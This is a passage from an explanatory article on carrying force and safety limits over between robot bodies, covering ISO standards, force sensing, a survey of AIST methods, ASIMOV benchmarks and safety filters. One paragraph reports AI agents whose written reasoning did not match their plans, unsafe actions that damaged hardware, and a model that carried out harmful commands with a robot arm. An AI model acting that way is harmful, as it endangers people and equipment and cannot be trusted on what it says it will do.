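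Some of that memory is available to the other hand. Gordon, Forssberg and Iwasaki (1994) found that after lifting an object with one hand, people could scale their force to its weight when they lifted it with the other. Salimi and colleagues (2000) found that the transfer is much poorer when the object's weight is off-centre. If the heavy side is on the left, the thumb has to lift harder in a right-handed grip, but the index finger has to in a left-handed one. Someone who still lifts harder with the thumb after changing hands will therefore tilt the object, whereas lifting harder on the left works with either hand. The mistake resembles KB's mirror-writing, in which his left hand repeated movements defined relative to the body.

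A person's two hands have similar skin and strength, so these experiments are an easy test of transfer. They don't show how well people would choose a grip force with a foot or a pair of pliers.

### When gentleness was never learned

Protective limits are harder to carry over from a weak robot. If a small, light arm can't push with more than 50 N, its recordings fit the rule "never push anyone's chest with more than 140 N", but they fit "push as hard as you like" equally well. A policy trained on them may bump into people freely because doing so never caused harm. The same policy could be dangerous on a stronger arm.

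The protective limit applied to the weak robot too, but the robot's build kept it from exceeding the limit, so the policy never had to learn it. A stronger robot therefore has to be given the limit or learn it. Methods that infer constraints from demonstrations, such as the one tested on the simulated ant, can't discover a rule that the demonstrator was unable to break. For the same reason, a perfect safety record on a weak robot is little evidence of how the policy will behave on a strong one.

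The robot safety standard ISO 10218-1:2025 now has a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, with less demanding requirements for their control systems, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, says a robot's class depends on its mass, maximum force and maximum speed. The less demanding requirements are sensible for weak robots, but they give engineers a reason to be careful when using a weak robot's recordings to train a policy for a strong one.

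A weak robot can also become dangerous by picking up a tool. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the company Universal Robots asks whether a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife is acceptable near people. A force of 10 N is mild when spread over 1 cm² of skin, but on 1 mm² it produces a hundred times the pressure. The relevant limit is therefore on pressure, and a force limit can replace it only when the contact area is known. This is one reason not to call a robot safe without saying what it's doing. Zanella and colleagues note that under the 2025 standard, engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, and no longer the robot itself.

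A protective limit on force sometimes has to be raised. Someone performing cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) pushes on the chest with several hundred newtons, which hurts and may break ribs, because the patient would otherwise die. The right limit for a given chest therefore depends on the patient's condition and not on the rescuer's body, so a robot and a paramedic should aim for the same compression.

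Moving slowly is more useful than the table-tennis ball example suggests, because it gives people time to notice a robot and step away. But low speed is only a means of giving them that time. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and takes 0.1 s to react needs 0.2 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² and 0.6 m if it brakes at 1 m/s². So robots moving at the same speed can differ in how well they protect people, and one that brakes harder can move faster while offering the same protection.

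### Transferring force and touch between robots

Most shared action formats describe where a gripper should go, which doesn't determine how hard it will press. Suppose a policy sets a gripper's target 2 cm below the surface of a rigid table. Many controllers behave like a spring that pulls the gripper towards its target. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, the gripper presses on the table with 10 N, and with 5,000 N/m it presses with 100 N. Even KITE specifies only the positions and directions of contacts, not their forces.

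One remedy is to record force directly. In *Feel the Force* (2025), Adeniji and colleagues had people do tasks while wearing a glove that measured contact forces. The policy learned to predict both force and motion, and a controller on a Franka arm adjusted the gripper to produce the predicted force. The robot succeeded in 77% of attempts across five tasks that required careful force control. A newton is the same on every body, but a person's grip force also depends on the friction of their skin. Someone might hold a 0.3 kg cup securely with 2 N per finger, while a robot whose fingertips have a friction coefficient of 0.5 would drop it using the same force.

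Other groups try to match touch signals between bodies. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes TactAlign and UniTacHand as methods of this kind, and Tactile-VLA as a way to give touch signals to a VLA. The paper cautions that the same reading can mean different things on two robots, because their sensors may be in different places or measure differently. Calibrating each sensor in newtons would help, but a robot with sensors only in its fingertips would still miss an object pressing against its palm.

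New robots may also come with little data about force. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind can adapt its on-device model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Those examples may be enough to show how the new body moves, but successful demonstrations rarely show the robot crushing an object such as a cup, so a small set of them contains little information about how much force is too much.

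### What the AIST survey found about safety

In their August 2026 survey, Domae and colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) sorted 21 systems or groups of related methods by what the methods share between robots and by where the main work remains on a new robot. That work could be connecting plans to the robot's skills, aligning commands with its controller, managing contact and force, or safety and recovery (stopping safely after a failure and then resuming). They placed none of the 21 in this last category.

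This doesn't mean that safety is solved, or that none of the methods has any safeguards. The coders gave each group only one main category, and chose safety and recovery only when it was a central unresolved part of the method. A method that still can't send usable commands to a new robot belongs in an earlier category, even if it would also be unsafe on that robot. The survey also focuses on general-purpose policies for handling objects, so it largely leaves out the separate field of research on collision forces and safe controllers.

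The coding was also fairly subjective. Three researchers classified the 21 methods independently, and all three agreed on where work remains for only 10 of them. Their agreement score was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about whether a method's main problem was its controller or its contact with objects, so the low score casts less doubt on the empty category than it might seem to.

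Domae and colleagues conclude that safe stopping and recovery have not yet become a central research target for these models. This is plausible given what they found when they looked for basic information about how nine groups of systems had been tested on new robots. For seven of the nine, they couldn't find counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries in the papers or public supplements. If a policy succeeds in 80% of attempts, readers usually can't tell whether the other 20% failed harmlessly or a researcher repeatedly had to use the emergency stop.

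### Telling a model what its body can do

Engineers can also state a robot's limits in words and leave the model to apply them. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well this works. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with methods for writing and improving safety rules in ordinary language. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) added a test of limits specific to a particular robot.

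In one example, the robot can carry 10 kg per arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and can't lift more than 20 kg. The model is given a picture and must point to the objects that meet these limits. An answer counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object. Across 164 pairs of pictures and limits, the models available in September 2025 had violation rates of 38.6% to 75%. Limits on the robot's gripper accounted for the largest share of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and tied for the largest share of GPT-5's, which may partly reflect how many of the questions were about grippers.

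Some failures had little to do with physics. One model was told that its gripper must not touch anything hot from friction, and had to point to the items that met this constraint. It correctly identified a smoking section of rope as too hot, but pointed to it because it had misread the request as one for items that broke the constraint.

Jindal and colleagues trained a model on just 200 more examples, teaching it to list every object, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and only then point. Further training penalised it for pointing to forbidden objects. It then had the lowest violation rate of the models they compared. Its general pointing accuracy didn't change significantly, which suggests that it didn't achieve the low rate by pointing to almost nothing. But the training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller for limits stated in other ways.

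The test also combines limits of the robot's body with limits that protect others. Exceeding a payload limit mainly endangers the robot and its load, while breaking a sterility rule endangers a patient. A single score doesn't show which kind of limit a model fails to account for.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that this newer model is significantly better at following stated limits. They say it stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes once the area is clear. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it's unsure. Even so, Google DeepMind tells users in its official description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

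### Instruction, policy or controller

A protective limit can be part of the instruction, the learned policy or the low-level controller that drives the motors.

| Where the limit is | Main advantage | Main risk on a new body |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Can cover dangers that are hard to measure, such as handing hot coffee to a child | The model may misread the limit or fail to act on it |
| Learned policy | Can choose another strategy, such as scooping up an object instead of pinching it | The policy may have learned a speed or effort that suited only the old body |
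| Low-level controller | Reacts quickly and applies to every command | The controller may have the wrong mass or load, or not know what the robot is touching |

An AI agent's written reasoning is weak protection against unsafe actions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes one that discussed the obstacles in its way but ignored them in its plans. In another evaluation, researchers stopped testing a model on real robots after its unsafe actions damaged hardware. People can also deliberately tell a robot to do harm. In a study of such attacks, GPT-6 Astra completed the harmful action with a physical arm in all five tasks, though the researchers tried each only once.

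A policy that has learned to be careful can avoid many collisions, but it may be too slow to soften one. In the spring model, the force peaks

(π/2) √(μ/k)

after first contact. For the chest, this is 21 milliseconds with the 5 kg robot and 47 milliseconds with the 50 kg robot. LAP sends a new motion every 40 milliseconds, and many policies carry out several motions before they look at the scene again. Controllers commonly update about a thousand times a second. They can't stop a heavy arm instantly either, so the surest protection is to limit its speed before any contact.

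One way to do this is a *safety filter*, which Zanella and colleagues describe as a layer between the policy and the motors. It takes the command the policy wants, u₀, and sends the closest command u that keeps the robot within its limit:

minimise |u − u₀|², subject to v ≤ F / √(μk).

When the robot's body changes, engineers update only the robot's mass and keep F, k and the person's mass the same. The filter works without information about the policy's inner workings, so it can also protect people from a policy that never learned to be gentle.

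However, the filter must be given the values of F and k that apply. Without reliable information about who is nearby, it has to use worst-case values. If someone's hand could become trapped, the 50 kg robot would have to move at 0.07 m/s all day. Cameras could detect when a faster speed is safe, but Zanella and colleagues say that most factories don't use such systems, partly because the technology isn't reliable enough. The filter can stop metal fingers from crushing the paper cup, but only the policy can produce a better plan, such as lifting the cup from below.

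Using all three therefore makes sense. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) says that VLAs need to work with safety-critical lower-level controllers. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places. If the policy and the controller rely on the same camera and it fails to detect a person, both can fail at once.

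The controller's settings need as much care as the policy. If an engineer copies the old robot's settings to the new one, the controller will calculate a speed limit of 0.84 m/s using an arm mass of 5 kg instead of 50 kg. Even if the filter enforces that limit correctly, the arm can hit someone's chest with 626 N.
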